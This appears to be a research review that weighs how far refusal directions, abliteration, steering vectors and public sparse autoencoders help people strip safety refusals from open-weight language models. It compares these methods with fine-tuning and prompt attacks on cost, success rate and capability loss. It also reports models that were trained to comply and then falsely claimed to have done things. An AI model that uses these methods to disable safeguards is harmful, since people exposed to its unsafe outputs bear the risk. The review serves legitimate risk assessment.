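| Harmful fine-tuning of all weights | 0.82 on average |
| Harmful fine-tuning with LoRA | 0.81 on average |
| Fine-tuning combined with a hidden trigger | 0.79 on average |
| Harmful fine-tuning in several languages | 0.76 on average |
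| Fine-tuning combined with a change of style | 0.76 on average |
| Disturbing the model's internal representation of the input | Comparatively mild on models of 7 to 8 billion parameters |
| Harmless fine-tuning, of all weights or with LoRA (two attacks) | 0.35 on average for Llama 3 8B Instruct |

The top three scores are so close that their order hardly matters. At least one attack scored 0.74 or more on every model, including five with special defences such as training to resist tampering. Some models already had fairly high scores before any attack, such as Mistral 7B Instruct at 0.64.

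In preliminary tests on larger models, harmful LoRA fine-tuning brought Qwen3-32B to 0.86 and Llama 3 70B to 0.93, slightly above the scores of the 8-billion-parameter models in the same families. These tests showed no sign that size alone protects a model from fine-tuning.

Each figure is the best of many attempts, so a person who fine-tunes a model once may do worse. But *Badllama 3* puts the price of fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model at under 50 cents a run, so 40 runs would cost less than $20. Checking the results would take more effort, though a standard toolkit automates much of that.

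The limit on how much ability the model may lose matters more. When Hossain and colleagues dropped this limit and looked only for harmful answers, full fine-tuning reduced Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%. A model in that state would give little useful help, even though it would comply with many requests.

None of the nine attacks in *TamperBench* used prompts alone or edited the refusal direction. *TamperBench* therefore shows how strong the fine-tuning baseline is, but not whether an interpretability method would beat it.

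### Fine-tuning against abliteration

Two groups have tested fine-tuning and abliteration on the same models. In *Behind Harmful Compliance*, Kabir and Tiganj (2026) made three altered versions each of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They fine-tuned the first on harmful requests with compliant answers. They trained the second by reinforcement learning, using another model to reward harmful answers, so they only had to supply the requests. They abliterated the third. A language model rated the answers from 1 to 5 for harmful compliance, and all three methods scored close to 5 on both models.

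The three methods therefore produced similar compliance, but their other effects differed. Averaged over five tests of general ability, fine-tuning lowered the Qwen model's score by about 3 percentage points and the Llama model's by about 18. Abliteration changed each average by less than 1 point. Reinforcement learning raised the Qwen average by about 3 points and lowered the Llama average by about 3. The models trained with reinforcement learning also claimed to have completed actions they could not perform and made up facts about things that don't exist, so they looked very compliant while giving users bad information.

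Dombrowski and colleagues found a similar difference in open-ended answers. They asked their Llama models 100 harmless trivia questions and had another language model rate the replies. Fine-tuned models typically scored 10 to 30 percentage points below the originals, though the gap was smaller for larger models. Removing the refusal direction left scores about the same.

These results give abliteration a real advantage, but probably a smaller one than the averages suggest. Kabir and Tiganj trained on only 64 requests and found that further fine-tuning increased harmful compliance but reduced ability, so an attacker could stop sooner or adjust the training. Hossain and colleagues adjusted it and reached high scores while losing no more than 10% on MMLU-Pro. But MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test, and Dombrowski and colleagues saw answer quality fall in models whose multiple-choice accuracy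 had barely changed. Settling the matter would require comparing carefully tuned fine-tuning with abliteration on long, open-ended answers to harmful requests, which none of these studies did.

The advantage would also matter less for large models if the narrowing that Dombrowski and colleagues observed continues. The evidence for it covers only the refusal direction, since none of these experiments tested a published sparse autoencoder.

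### The routes side by side

The table lists the measurements for each route, with "not measured" where these experiments produced no figure. The experimenters did not measure skill, because they were specialists and did not time beginners, so the skill column describes what a person has to do.

| Route | Computing | Data | Skill | Permanence | Capability kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Under $0.50 for 8 billion parameters, under $2.50 for 70 billion (*Badllama 3*) | 51 requests with answers (Dombrowski and colleagues) | Preparing examples and running a training job; level not measured | Permanent in the altered copy | About 3 to 18 points lost on general tests (Kabir and Tiganj); 10% or less of MMLU-Pro score after a search (Hossain and colleagues) |
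| Reinforcement learning | Not measured | 64 requests, no answers (Kabir and Tiganj) | Running a more complex training job with a judge model; level not measured | Permanent in the altered copy | From 3 points gained to 3 lost, with more invented facts (Kabir and Tiganj) |
| Prompt attack | None for a handwritten prompt; 630 to 25,600 forward passes for an automated search (Che and colleagues) | None for a ready-made prompt | Typing or pasting text; level not measured | One conversation | Weights unchanged; quality of the answers not measured |
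| Trained disturbance of activations | 600 forward and 600 backward passes (Che and colleagues) | Requests with answers | Running software that alters activations; level not measured | Only while the software applies it | 10% or less of MMLU-Pro score lost, by design of the test (Hossain and colleagues) |
| Abliteration | No training; price not measured | Harmful and harmless requests, no answers | Running software that edits weights; level not measured | Permanent in the altered copy | Average change under 1 point (Kabir and Tiganj) |
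| Uncensored derivative | Only what it takes to run the model | None | Downloading and running a model; level not measured | Permanent in the downloaded copy | Not measured |

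## Experiments with refusal directions and steering vectors

Abliteration removes refusals about as well as fine-tuning and seems to reduce the model's ability less. It is the clearest example of interpretability research giving people a new way to remove safeguards. How much it added depends on what the original experiment showed and what a person still has to do now that the result is public.

### One direction in 13 chat models

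Arditi and colleagues tested models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3) with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they compared the average activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions at many points in the network, which gave them many candidate directions. They tested these on 32 more instructions of each type and kept the direction whose removal suppressed refusals most, provided that adding it caused refusals and removing it barely changed the model's behaviour on harmless requests.

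Removing a direction is slightly different from steering against it:

x' = x − (r·x)r

Here r is the refusal direction, scaled to a length of 1, and r·x measures how far the activation x extends along r. The formula removes that component and leaves the rest of x unchanged, whereas steering shifts every activation by the same amount. Abliteration builds the subtraction into the weights, and Arditi and colleagues proved that this has the same effect as subtracting while the model runs.

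Each model received 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public test set that covers ten subjects, including malware, fraud and harassment. Software searched the answers for refusal phrases, and Llama Guard 2, a Meta model, classified them as safe or unsafe. The original models refused nearly every instruction. Removing the refusal direction reduced refusals and produced unsafe answers across the models. On Llama 3 8B, refusals fell from 95% to 1%, and answers classified as unsafe rose from 3% to 85%.

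This is evidence that the direction is necessary for refusal. To show that it is also sufficient, Arditi and colleagues added it while the models processed 100 harmless instructions, and the models began to refuse those too. Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

The experiment shows that the direction controls refusal, but it doesn't show what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that it might stand for something like "harm" or "danger". In four models, they found that harmful requests already activated the same direction before refusal training, which suggests that the training uses a distinction the model had already learned. They also found that one prompt attack on the smallest Qwen model suppressed this direction. If that holds more widely, some prompt attacks exploit the same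 weakness as abliteration, but the finding rests on one prompt and one model.

On a second test set, HarmBench, the results depended heavily on the system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before every conversation. The table gives the share of 159 harmful requests that each model answered.

| Model | Abliterated, with system prompt | Abliterated, without it | Best prompt attack tailored to each request, with system prompt |
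|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% | 34.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% | 28.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% | 36.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% | 79.5% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 74.8% | 83.5% |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0% | 79.2% | 54.5% |

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave out the system prompt, so the higher Llama 2 figures are the relevant ones. But the prompt attacks would probably also have done better without the system prompt, and Arditi and colleagues give no figures for that. The table therefore doesn't show that abliteration works better than a good prompt attack on Llama 2.

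Most of the models kept their abilities, losing on average less than 1% on tests of general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, which was usually too little to distinguish from chance. The main exceptions were Yi 34B and Qwen 7B, which lost 6.3 percentage points on a set of mathematical word problems. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell for all 13 models, by between 1.0 and 5.9 points. Many of its questions concern conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to subjects that models refuse to discuss. When asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the original Llama 3 8B rejected the premise, while the abliterated version answered as if it were true.

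On Llama 3 8B, steering against the refusal direction suppressed refusals as well as removing the direction (abliteration) did, but it disrupted the model's ordinary answers more. The model's prediction error on those answers rose from 0.195 to 0.441 with steering, compared with 0.213 after removal. Both methods use the same vector, but steering probably does more damage because it also shifts the activations for harmless requests, which contain little of the refusal direction for removal to take out.

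All 13 models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be more resistant.

### What a published vector saves

In their ethics statement, Arditi and colleagues say that removing refusals from a 70-billion-parameter model costs less than $5 in computing. They accept that their method "marginally lowers the bar", since it needs no further training or set of harmful answers. But people could already remove refusals by fine-tuning, and Arditi and colleagues conclude that the method "does not substantially alter the risk profile of open sourcing models".

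The researchers' figures support that conclusion, although they had an obvious interest in reaching it about their own work. They also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, which took about ten minutes on one graphics processor. The fine-tuned model refused nothing, and 92% of its answers were unsafe, compared with 85% after they removed the refusal direction instead. Most of the effort went into the training examples. They had another model write five answers to each harmful instruction, then discarded the refusals and harmless replies, which left 243 usable pairs.

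Abliteration avoids that work. But fine-tuning has since become so cheap that, for models of this size, abliteration's main advantages are that it is more convenient and better preserves the model's abilities.

Publishing a vector adds much less than publishing the method, because a vector fits only one model and anyone with that model can recompute it. Arditi and colleagues did this in about five minutes for models of up to 14 billion parameters and about an hour for larger ones, which they ran on four graphics processors. The instructions they averaged over came from public test sets. If the vector for a 70-billion-parameter model were withheld after the paper came out, a capable person could therefore recompute it with roughly an hour of machine time.

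Withholding the finding itself might have made more difference, because someone who didn't know that one direction could control refusal would have had less reason to look for it. But other researchers were already close, and one of them would probably have found the same thing fairly soon. Arditi and colleagues trace the idea to a 2023 post by their co-author Nina Panickssery, and cite Wang and Shu, who had used steering vectors to bypass refusals before them.

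Not every direction computed in this way works well, but the hour already includes the search for the best candidate, and the paper explains how to run it. A tested, published vector would therefore probably save its users no more than that hour. Arditi and colleagues think their way of finding the direction is "likely not optimal", so somebody who wanted the best result might prefer to start again with a newer method.

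The argument so far assumes a person who can follow a technical paper. A ready-made vector might help a less skilled person more, but anyone who can apply a vector can probably learn to compute one, using software that records and averages activations. This is an inference, because none of these experiments timed beginners.

Steering libraries probably help less skilled users more than published vectors do. A library such as nnsight records and alters activations, so its users don't have to write that code themselves. This makes vectors easier to compute as well as to apply, which makes published vectors less useful. The library's uplift is limited too, because its users still have to load a model, choose examples and check the results, and a person who can do that could also use public fine-tuning tools.

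People who can't program are unlikely to use a software library. They can steer some models through Neuronpedia's website, but its operators decide which models and vectors to offer and can withdraw them, as a company can with a closed model. An uncensored derivative or an automated removal tool would serve non-programmers better.

### Vectors made for harmless purposes

Researchers and developers also make steering vectors for purposes unrelated to refusal, such as changing a model's personality or the format of its answers. Three studies from 2026 found that such vectors can still weaken refusals.

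In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested steering vectors on Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and four Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They modelled their vectors on ones that other researchers had released for traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness. They made each vector by averaging the difference in activations between answers that showed the trait and answers that showed its opposite. They then gave the steered models the 100 harmful JailbreakBench requests, both as written and with two simple prompt attacks.

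In the most striking case, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 4% of the harmful requests without steering and 42% with the self-awareness vector. Adding a simple prompt attack raised this to 80%. Steering usually had a smaller effect, changing the success rate by less than 15 percentage points in either direction when there was no prompt attack. With prompt attacks, the effects were much larger, with increases of up to 57 points and decreases of up to 50. A vector for coordinating with other AI systems made models more resistant.

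The vectors' names were a poor guide to their effects, but their geometry predicted those effects well. Li and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each vector and the refusal direction, which is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. Vectors that pointed away from the refusal direction made attacks more successful. In every model except the smallest, this similarity accounted for at least 85% of the variation between vectors in the success of one of the prompt attacks.

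The overlap predicts which vectors will weaken safety, but when Li and colleagues removed the refusal direction from the vectors, the average effect on safety shrank by only about 15% to 25% in those five models. They suggest that refusal may involve several directions, or that later layers of the model restore the direction they removed.

In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) looked at the same problem from a developer's point of view. They built one vector to stop models refusing harmless requests and another to make them answer in JSON, a standard format for structured data. Both worked. On Gemma 7B, for example, the compliance vector cut refusals of harmless requests from 18% to 1%, and the JSON vector raised the share of correctly formatted answers from 69% to 81%.

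Both vectors also made the models answer more of the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench without any prompt attack. The compliance vector, which was designed to discourage refusals, raised the rate for Llama 3 8B from 2% to 38.5%. The JSON vector, a better example of one with a harmless purpose, raised the rate for Llama 2 7B from 0% to 11.5%. An automated prompt attack succeeded 77% of the time on the unsteered Llama 2 model, 95% with the compliance vector and about 89% with the JSON vector. Two other attacks also succeeded more often with the vectors, but Xiong and colleagues tried those on only 50 requests, so the smallest gain, 4 points, was two extra answers.

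Xiong and colleagues attribute the effect to the opening words of the reply. Steering changed the model's predictions most in the first few words, where a model normally starts either to apologise or to help. When a reply opens with the first line of a JSON file instead of an apology, the model tends to continue in the same way.

In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) looked for a direction they could remove from a steering vector to restore refusals, without losing the vector's intended effect or making the model refuse more harmless requests. They tested this method with three vectors (corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness) on harmful requests, both plain and with six prompt attacks. The table shows the average success rate over all these conditions.

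| Condition | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original steering vectors | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Vectors without the refusal direction | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Vectors without the learned direction | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

The cleaned vectors kept 88% to 113% of their intended effect, depending on the model, and refusals of harmless requests rose by at most about 4 percentage points. Both Qwen models were more resistant to attack with the cleaned vectors than without steering.

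This experiment also suggests that the jump from 4% to 42% is a possible outcome rather than a typical one. On the same Qwen 14B model, the three original vectors raised the success rate of plain harmful requests by an average of only 5.2 percentage points, even at the strongest setting. The figures aren't strictly comparable, though, because the two teams, which share two members, used different judges.

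Harmless vectors give little or no extra help to someone who wants to remove safeguards and could use a refusal direction or fine-tune the model instead. Llama 2 7B answered 11.5% of the HarmBench requests when steered with the JSON vector, and between 23% and 80% of a subset of them after abliteration, depending on the system prompt.

The risk is greater for people who want to keep the safeguards and don't realise they are weakening them. Xiong and colleagues recommend testing the safety of a steered model before deployment, and a publisher could clean a vector before release. Cleaning protects only against accidents, because anyone who wants the original effect can compute an uncleaned vector. A publisher also can't screen a collection by deleting the vectors labelled "refusal", because labels such as "self-awareness" and "JSON" wouldn't look suspicious. Xiong and colleagues cite work by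 Korznikov and colleagues in which even random directions, as well as some taken from sparse autoencoders, weakened a model's safeguards.

### Whether refusal is one direction

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) argue that refusal is more than a single direction. If it were a single direction, one good vector per model would be enough to remove it. They computed separate directions for 11 categories of request in three models, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. Some categories concerned safety, such as hate speech and help with crimes. Others covered requests that were incomplete, beyond the model's abilities or addressed to it as if it were human, and one consisted of harmless requests that models wrongly refuse.

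The 11 directions were clearly different. Their cosine similarities were typically between 0.4 and 0.6 in Gemma, and some pairs were almost at right angles. But adding almost any of them made the model refuse nearly everything, harmful or not. The refusals differed in style. One direction produced legal and moral warnings, while another made the model explain that it wasn't human. Joad and colleagues attribute the shared effect to a common core of sparse-autoencoder features.

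Removing a direction is the relevant test for removing safeguards. Joad and colleagues removed each direction in turn and measured the share of previously refused harmful requests that the model no longer refused. This share ranged from 0% to 73.5%. Removing a direction computed from general safety refusals eliminated only 12.5% of refusals on Qwen, 14.1% on Llama and 1.8% on Gemma. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories eliminated 87.1%, 69.5% and 81.1%, respectively.

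These figures are hard to reconcile with the same paper's statement that removing the safety direction made safety refusals fall sharply and left mainly the other kinds. They also seem to contradict the results of Arditi and colleagues, who nearly eliminated refusals in the same Llama model with one direction. The teams' choice of examples may partly explain the discrepancies. Arditi and colleagues averaged over 128 harmful instructions from three collections, so their direction was itself a mixture. Joad and colleagues used 32 examples for each category and tested the directions on a wider range of requests.

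In Li and Kasneci's experiment, removing the standard refusal direction from a steering vector restored little of the model's safety, which suggests that this direction is not the whole mechanism. Removing a single learned direction instead restored most or all of the safety. They also tried removing two, four or eight directions on Qwen 7B. Removing two gave slightly more protection than removing one but lost more than half of the vector's intended effect, and removing four or eight gave no more protection than removing one. It seems that removing one direction can restore most of the model's safety, but that some ways of choosing the direction work much better than others.

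If refusal has several components, a vector computed from one category of request may fail on others, so most published vectors are less useful than the single-direction account implies. A vector that tests have shown to work on many categories is more useful. But the successful mixture in Joad and colleagues' experiment was still a difference between two averages. Knowing that the examples should be varied is enough to reproduce it, and that knowledge is now public too.

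### Compliance and competence

A model that no longer refuses may still fail to help. In an example from Arditi and colleagues, an abliterated Llama 3 70B was asked for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat. It agreed to help but then explained that the Earth is round. An abliterated Gemma 7B responded to a request for a bomb with a useless recipe based on baking soda. A search for refusal phrases would miss both failures.

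Judging the content of the answers helps but leaves some uncertainty. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026), one automated judge found harmful content in 75.1% of the answers abliterated models gave to requests they no longer refused, while another found it in only 55.8%. Neither figure shows whether the harmful answers were correct.

Tests of agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks, come closer to measuring competence because they show whether the model completes a task. *Applying Refusal-Vector Ablation to Llama 3.1 70B Agents* (2024) describes a test of the 70-billion-parameter model on 28 harmful tasks. In an ordinary chat, the model refused all 28 requests. With access to tools, the unaltered model completed 18 of the tasks and refused 7. After the refusal direction was removed, it refused or failed only 2. Its performance on harmless tasks fell slightly, possibly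 by chance.

Removing the refusals therefore didn't make this model incompetent. But it added only about eight completed tasks, because the unaltered model was already willing to do most of them once it had tools. If the unaltered model's refusals in chat had been the baseline, abliteration would have appeared to add 26. The test is small and uses a model from 2024, but it shows how much the apparent uplift depends on measuring the unaltered model under the same conditions.

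Removing the refusal direction damages some models more than others. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) counts the unsafe actions that agents attempted on 200 harmful requests, so its results don't depend on how a model words its replies. The simplest form of removal made a Gemma model produce degenerate text, which the paper calls "a capability collapse, not a safety gain". A low rate of unsafe actions after removal therefore doesn't prove that the safeguards held, since the model may no longer be able to act sensibly.

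Prompt attacks can also leave a model's competence intact. In *AgentHarm* (2024), Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a prompt attack scored 81.9% on the harmful tasks it did not refuse and 82% on comparable harmless ones. GPT-4o scored 84.2% and 89.9%, respectively. Both models are closed, and *AgentHarm* did not test refusal directions, but the scores suggest that abliteration would not necessarily produce a more capable assistant than a prompt attack.

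## Experiments with public sparse autoencoders

A published sparse autoencoder saves people more work than a published refusal direction, but that matters for safeguards only if its features are good at removing refusals. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) came close to testing this directly in *The Rogue Scalpel*, where they steered a chat model with features from a public sparse autoencoder and compared the effect with that of random directions.

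### Features and random directions

The random directions are a control because a computer can generate them instantly and they contain no information about the model. If steering with a feature weakens refusals no more than steering with a random direction does, the information in the dictionary isn't helping the attacker.

Korznikov and colleagues used the sparse autoencoder that Goodfire released for Llama 3.1 8B. They added 1,000 of its features, one at a time, to the model's activations while it answered the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. Without steering, the model complied with none of them. Another model, Qwen3-8B, judged whether each answer was harmful and counted incoherent or repetitive answers as safe. People checked 100 of the answers it had labeled harmful and found that 94 were. They did not check the answers labeled safe, so the true rates could be somewhat higher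 than reported.

Steering with features produced harmful answers 4.6% of the time, the same rate as steering the same model with 1,000 random directions. Of the features, 817 produced harmful answers to at least one request and 353 to at least five, compared with 387 of the random directions to at least five. (One caption in the paper gives 668 features instead of 353.) The most effective feature worked on 35 of the 100 requests.

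Some features seem to be better at this than others. If every feature had the same independent 4.6% chance on each request, about 990 would have worked at least once, and it would be practically impossible for any to work 35 times. However, the features' labels did not indicate which features were effective. The most effective feature had a label about verbs that express possibility, such as "might", and other effective ones concerned brand identity and giving a list of options. A feature for Portuguese made the model answer in Portuguese, as intended, but also made it comply with a request it had refused.

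Testing a feature on a few harmful requests doesn't reveal much either. A feature that worked on one category of request was usually little better than average on another, so a publisher would have to test every feature on a very large set of requests to be confident it was harmless.

Li and colleagues could predict which trait vectors would weaken safety from how far they pointed away from the refusal direction. But Korznikov and colleagues found that the 30 most harmful features were almost at right angles to that direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.03. They think steering interferes with refusal in some more complicated way. A publisher who screened vectors against the refusal direction would therefore catch many of the vectors Li and colleagues studied, but hardly any of these features.

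### Which figures can be compared

The two rates of 4.6% are not directly comparable, because Korznikov and colleagues applied the features and the random directions at different depths in the network. Goodfire's sparse autoencoder fits only one layer, and random directions generally have less effect at that layer than at the depth where they were tested. The features may therefore have a small advantage over random directions applied at the same depth.

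A smaller experiment avoided this problem by applying 1,000 features and 1,000 random directions in the same place and at the same strength. The features succeeded 1 to 4 percentage points more often. But the experiment used only one harmful request, and the gap could easily be larger, smaller or absent on others, because compliance varies widely by topic. With random steering on the full test, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 13% of the requests about fraud and deception but only 0.1% of those about sexual content or economic harm.

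The figures in *The Rogue Scalpel* also changed between versions. In the first version, from September 2025, random directions raised harmful compliance from 0% to between 2% and 27%, depending on the model, and features added another 2 to 4 points. The abstract on the website of ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, gives a lower range of 1–13% for random directions and describes the features' effect as "comparable". The later wording fits the full test better than the claim that features are clearly more dangerous.

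The first version also reported overall success rates of 11% for features on Llama and 17% for random directions on a different model. The difference might be entirely due to the models, so it doesn't show that features are weaker than random directions. In the revised experiment with one request, random directions succeeded at most 3% of the time on Falcon3 7B and up to 18% on Llama 3.1 8B. Isolating what the dictionary contributes would require comparing features and random directions on the same requests and at the same place in the same model.

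### What a dictionary adds for an attacker

On this evidence, a feature picked without regard to refusal has a marginal uplift of zero to a few percentage points over random numbers, which are free. Fine-tuning and removing the refusal direction are stronger alternatives. On the closely related Llama 3 8B, each produced unsafe answers to at least 85% of requests, so even the feature that worked on 35 requests has a large negative uplift compared with them. That feature would probably do slightly worse on new requests, since it was the best of 1,000 on these.

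An attacker could try one feature after another on the same request until one worked. This would take about 22 attempts on average at a success rate of 4.6%, and about 1,000 for requests with a rate of 0.1%. That is feasible with a small model, but the attacker could do the same with random directions, so the dictionary saves little or no effort.

Korznikov and colleagues also improved on single random directions without using a dictionary. They averaged a small group of random directions that had each worked on one harmful request, then tested the average on the rest of JailbreakBench. On average across models, this worked about four times as often as a single random direction. Compliance rose from 5.7% to 63.4% on Falcon3 7B and roughly doubled to 50.4% on Llama 3.1 70B, but it fell on Qwen2.5 32B. For this test they chose the steering strength that gave the most compliance, whereas in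 the main test they chose one that lowered Llama's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by less than 1%. The higher compliance rates may therefore have come with a greater loss of ability.

Korznikov and colleagues did not test what a determined person could do with a dictionary. They used 1,000 features from one layer of one model and did not look for features connected with refusal. They only turned features up, and only one at a time, whereas an attacker would more naturally find a refusal feature and turn it down. The results are good evidence that the average feature is not dangerous in itself, but much weaker evidence about what the most effective use of the whole dictionary could achieve.

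### Turning refusal up

O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for refusal features in order to make a model safer. They worked on Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, and trained their own dictionary of 24,576 features for it. Fewer than 100 of these were active while the model refused a single harmful request. Among them, they found five that increased refusals when amplified, and chose the one with the strongest and most consistent effect.

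Once the dictionary existed, the search needed no labels or large set of examples, and a feature found in one refusal affected responses to many other kinds of harmful request. Someone with a ready-made dictionary could presumably search it the same way, which is the best reason to think that publishing dictionaries could help attackers.

The table shows what happened when O'Brien and colleagues turned the feature up, compared with simply adding an instruction to consider safety before answering.

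| Phi-3 Mini | Unaltered | Safety instruction | Feature turned up | Feature turned up further |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 58.3% | 69.5% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Success of a multi-turn prompt attack | 55.9% | 29.4% | 42.7% | 32.6% |
| Harmless requests refused | 6.0% | 18.1% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 68.8% | 68.0% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| Mathematical word problems (GSM8K) | 82.5% | 83.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

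The feature made the model refuse more often, but at the higher setting the model also refused two-thirds of harmless requests from the same collection and lost about half its accuracy on the knowledge and mathematics tests. The written instruction protected better against the multi-turn attack with almost no loss of ability, though it was less effective against single harmful requests.

The model scored lower because it got more questions wrong, not because it refused to answer. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals in its answers to these tests. On the multiple-choice test, it developed a strong preference for answer C. Turning up a feature for Western philosophy, rather than refusal, could damage the model even more. In one answer, the model credited the computer scientist Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. In a smaller experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, refusals of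 harmful requests similarly rose from 60% to 80%, while accuracy on the mathematics test fell from 79% to 61%.

Turning the same feature down might also remove refusals, but the experiment by O'Brien and colleagues does not establish this. They cite work by Shabalin and colleagues that deliberately weakened refusal in Phi-3 Mini, but their own experiment turned the feature up until the model refused, which shows only that the feature can cause refusals. Turning it down would stop refusals only if the model depends on it, and the other four refusal features might be enough to keep the model refusing. In most of the models that Arditi and colleagues studied, adding the refusal direction caused refusals and removing it stopped them, whereas O'Brien and colleagues showed only the first effect for this feature.

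An attacker who switches a feature off might also do less harm to unrelated abilities than O'Brien and colleagues did when they amplified one, because switching it off changes only the activations in which it was already active. Removing the refusal direction likewise did less harm than steering against it. The experiment provides no estimate of how much ability the model would lose or how many refusals would remain.

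### More than one feature

Later work suggests that a single feature is often too weak to control refusal. In *REINS*, Ding, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a collection of 900 harmful requests disguised as ordinary professional tasks and trained their own dictionaries for two small Qwen3.5 models. The larger model, with 4 billion parameters, complied with 90.3% of the disguised requests before steering. When they steered it with an adapted version of O'Brien and colleagues' method, harmful answers fell to 65.0%, but little of that drop came from refusals. The model clearly refused only 2.3% of the requests, and 19% of its answers degenerated into useless text.

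Ding and colleagues did better by steering two groups of features at once. For each request, they suppressed features that supported the harmful answer the model was starting to give and strengthened a separate group associated with refusing. Harmful answers fell to 26.3% and clear refusals rose to 63.7%, while accuracy on MMLU-Pro dropped from 50.0% to 45.4%. Applying the steering only to requests that looked risky recovered almost all of the lost accuracy. Each step was much less effective alone. Suppressing the harmful features produced many answers that were safe but not refusals, and strengthening the refusal features still left many harmful answers.

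These were base models, without refusal training, and Ding and colleagues had revised the disguised requests until the larger model answered most of them. The single-feature method may have failed partly because there was little refusal to strengthen. In the same experiment, random features left the rate of harmful answers almost unchanged, at 90.4%. This result doesn't contradict *The Rogue Scalpel*, because a model that already complies with nine requests in ten has few refusals for a random feature to disrupt.

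Ding and colleagues' results suggest that refusing and continuing with a harmful answer depend on different features in these models. In the larger model, the features selected most often for each did not overlap at all. Someone using a dictionary to remove refusals might therefore need to choose and balance several features, which takes more skill than computing one refusal direction. This is an inference from how the method works as a defence, because Ding and colleagues did not run it in reverse.

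### How well dictionaries steer

Sparse autoencoders might also be poor tools for steering in general, which would explain their weak effect on refusals. In *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark of steering methods, Wu, Arora and colleagues compared them with prompting and fine-tuning and reported that even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov replied in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* (2025) that an easily interpreted feature doesn't necessarily change what the model writes. Choosing features by their effect on the output narrows the gap between SAEs and other steering methods. Goodfire has similarly warned about lookalike features, only one of which has much effect.

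A more recent experiment supports the reply. Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, used the public Gemma Scope sparse autoencoders to make Gemma 2 9B ask particular types of question about a topic, such as questions about causes or alternatives. The method chose up to 100 features at a time by their predicted effect on the model's activations. It beat a written instruction for five of the seven question types and did worse for the other two. The largest gap was for questions about when a claim applies, where steering succeeded 92.5% of the time and the instruction 25.5%.

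The comparison favours steering somewhat, because Morise reported the best result from a range of settings. But it shows that a public dictionary can be competitive when somebody chooses the features well. The 4.6% in *The Rogue Scalpel* is therefore a poor guide to how well carefully chosen features could remove safeguards.

The AxBench ranking doesn't carry over directly to refusals either. Prompting is a strong alternative to steering for changing the style or subject of an answer, because a chat model usually follows instructions. But chat models are trained to resist harmful instructions, so getting a harmful answer requires a prompt attack. Steering could conceivably compare better with prompting for this purpose than it does in AxBench. Fine-tuning remains a strong alternative in both cases.

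Morise also tried steering for safety, using a privately trained dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B. Steering with ten features raised the harmlessness of the model's answers to prompt attacks from 4.47 to 4.86 out of 5, as rated by a language model. Morise warns that applying the same direction with the opposite sign "may increase unsafe behavior", but did not test this. Only four of the ten features were obviously connected to harmful content, or to complying and refusing. The other six responded to more general conversational phrases, such as "Thank you for sharing". A person choosing features by their labels would probably have overlooked these six, and so would a publisher trying to remove everything related to safety.

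### Goodfire's moderated dictionaries

Goodfire filtered its dictionaries before releasing them and explained why it thought the release was safe. *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* (McGrath, Balsam and colleagues, 2024) reports that the company removed about 30% of the features from its dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B and about 3.5% from the one for Llama 3.3 70B. These figures include dead features, which never activate, so we can't tell how many features Goodfire removed because they were harmful, or whether the smaller model's dictionary contained more of them.

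Most of the harmful features concerned graphic descriptions of crimes, which came from the chat data Goodfire used for training. In a separate post, *Our Approach to Safety at Goodfire*, McGrath lists the filter's targets as harmful or dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviour. The company also filtered users' inputs to its hosted service and the model's answers. Safety researchers could apply for access to the removed features.

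This kind of filter can stop a visitor from turning up a gore feature to get a gory story, but it doesn't protect refusals. When Korznikov and colleagues used the moderated dictionary, they could still weaken refusals with features whose labels no moderator would have objected to.

They also tried the brand identity feature on Goodfire's hosted service, with the default settings. The paper prints five harmful answers, including a phishing email and a blackmail message. In some, the model gave a disclaimer and then complied, and in others it presented the harmful material as fiction. The five examples show that the service's protections could fail, but not how often. Several of the answers are also too generic to be of much help to a criminal.

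A stricter filter wouldn't solve this problem. Even if Goodfire had deleted every feature that Korznikov and colleagues found effective, a user could have done about as well with random directions. Filtering might still make sense for features that control refusal directly. Goodfire doesn't say in either post whether it found or removed such features. If it did remove them, the full dictionary may be more effective at removing safeguards than the moderated one used in the experiment.

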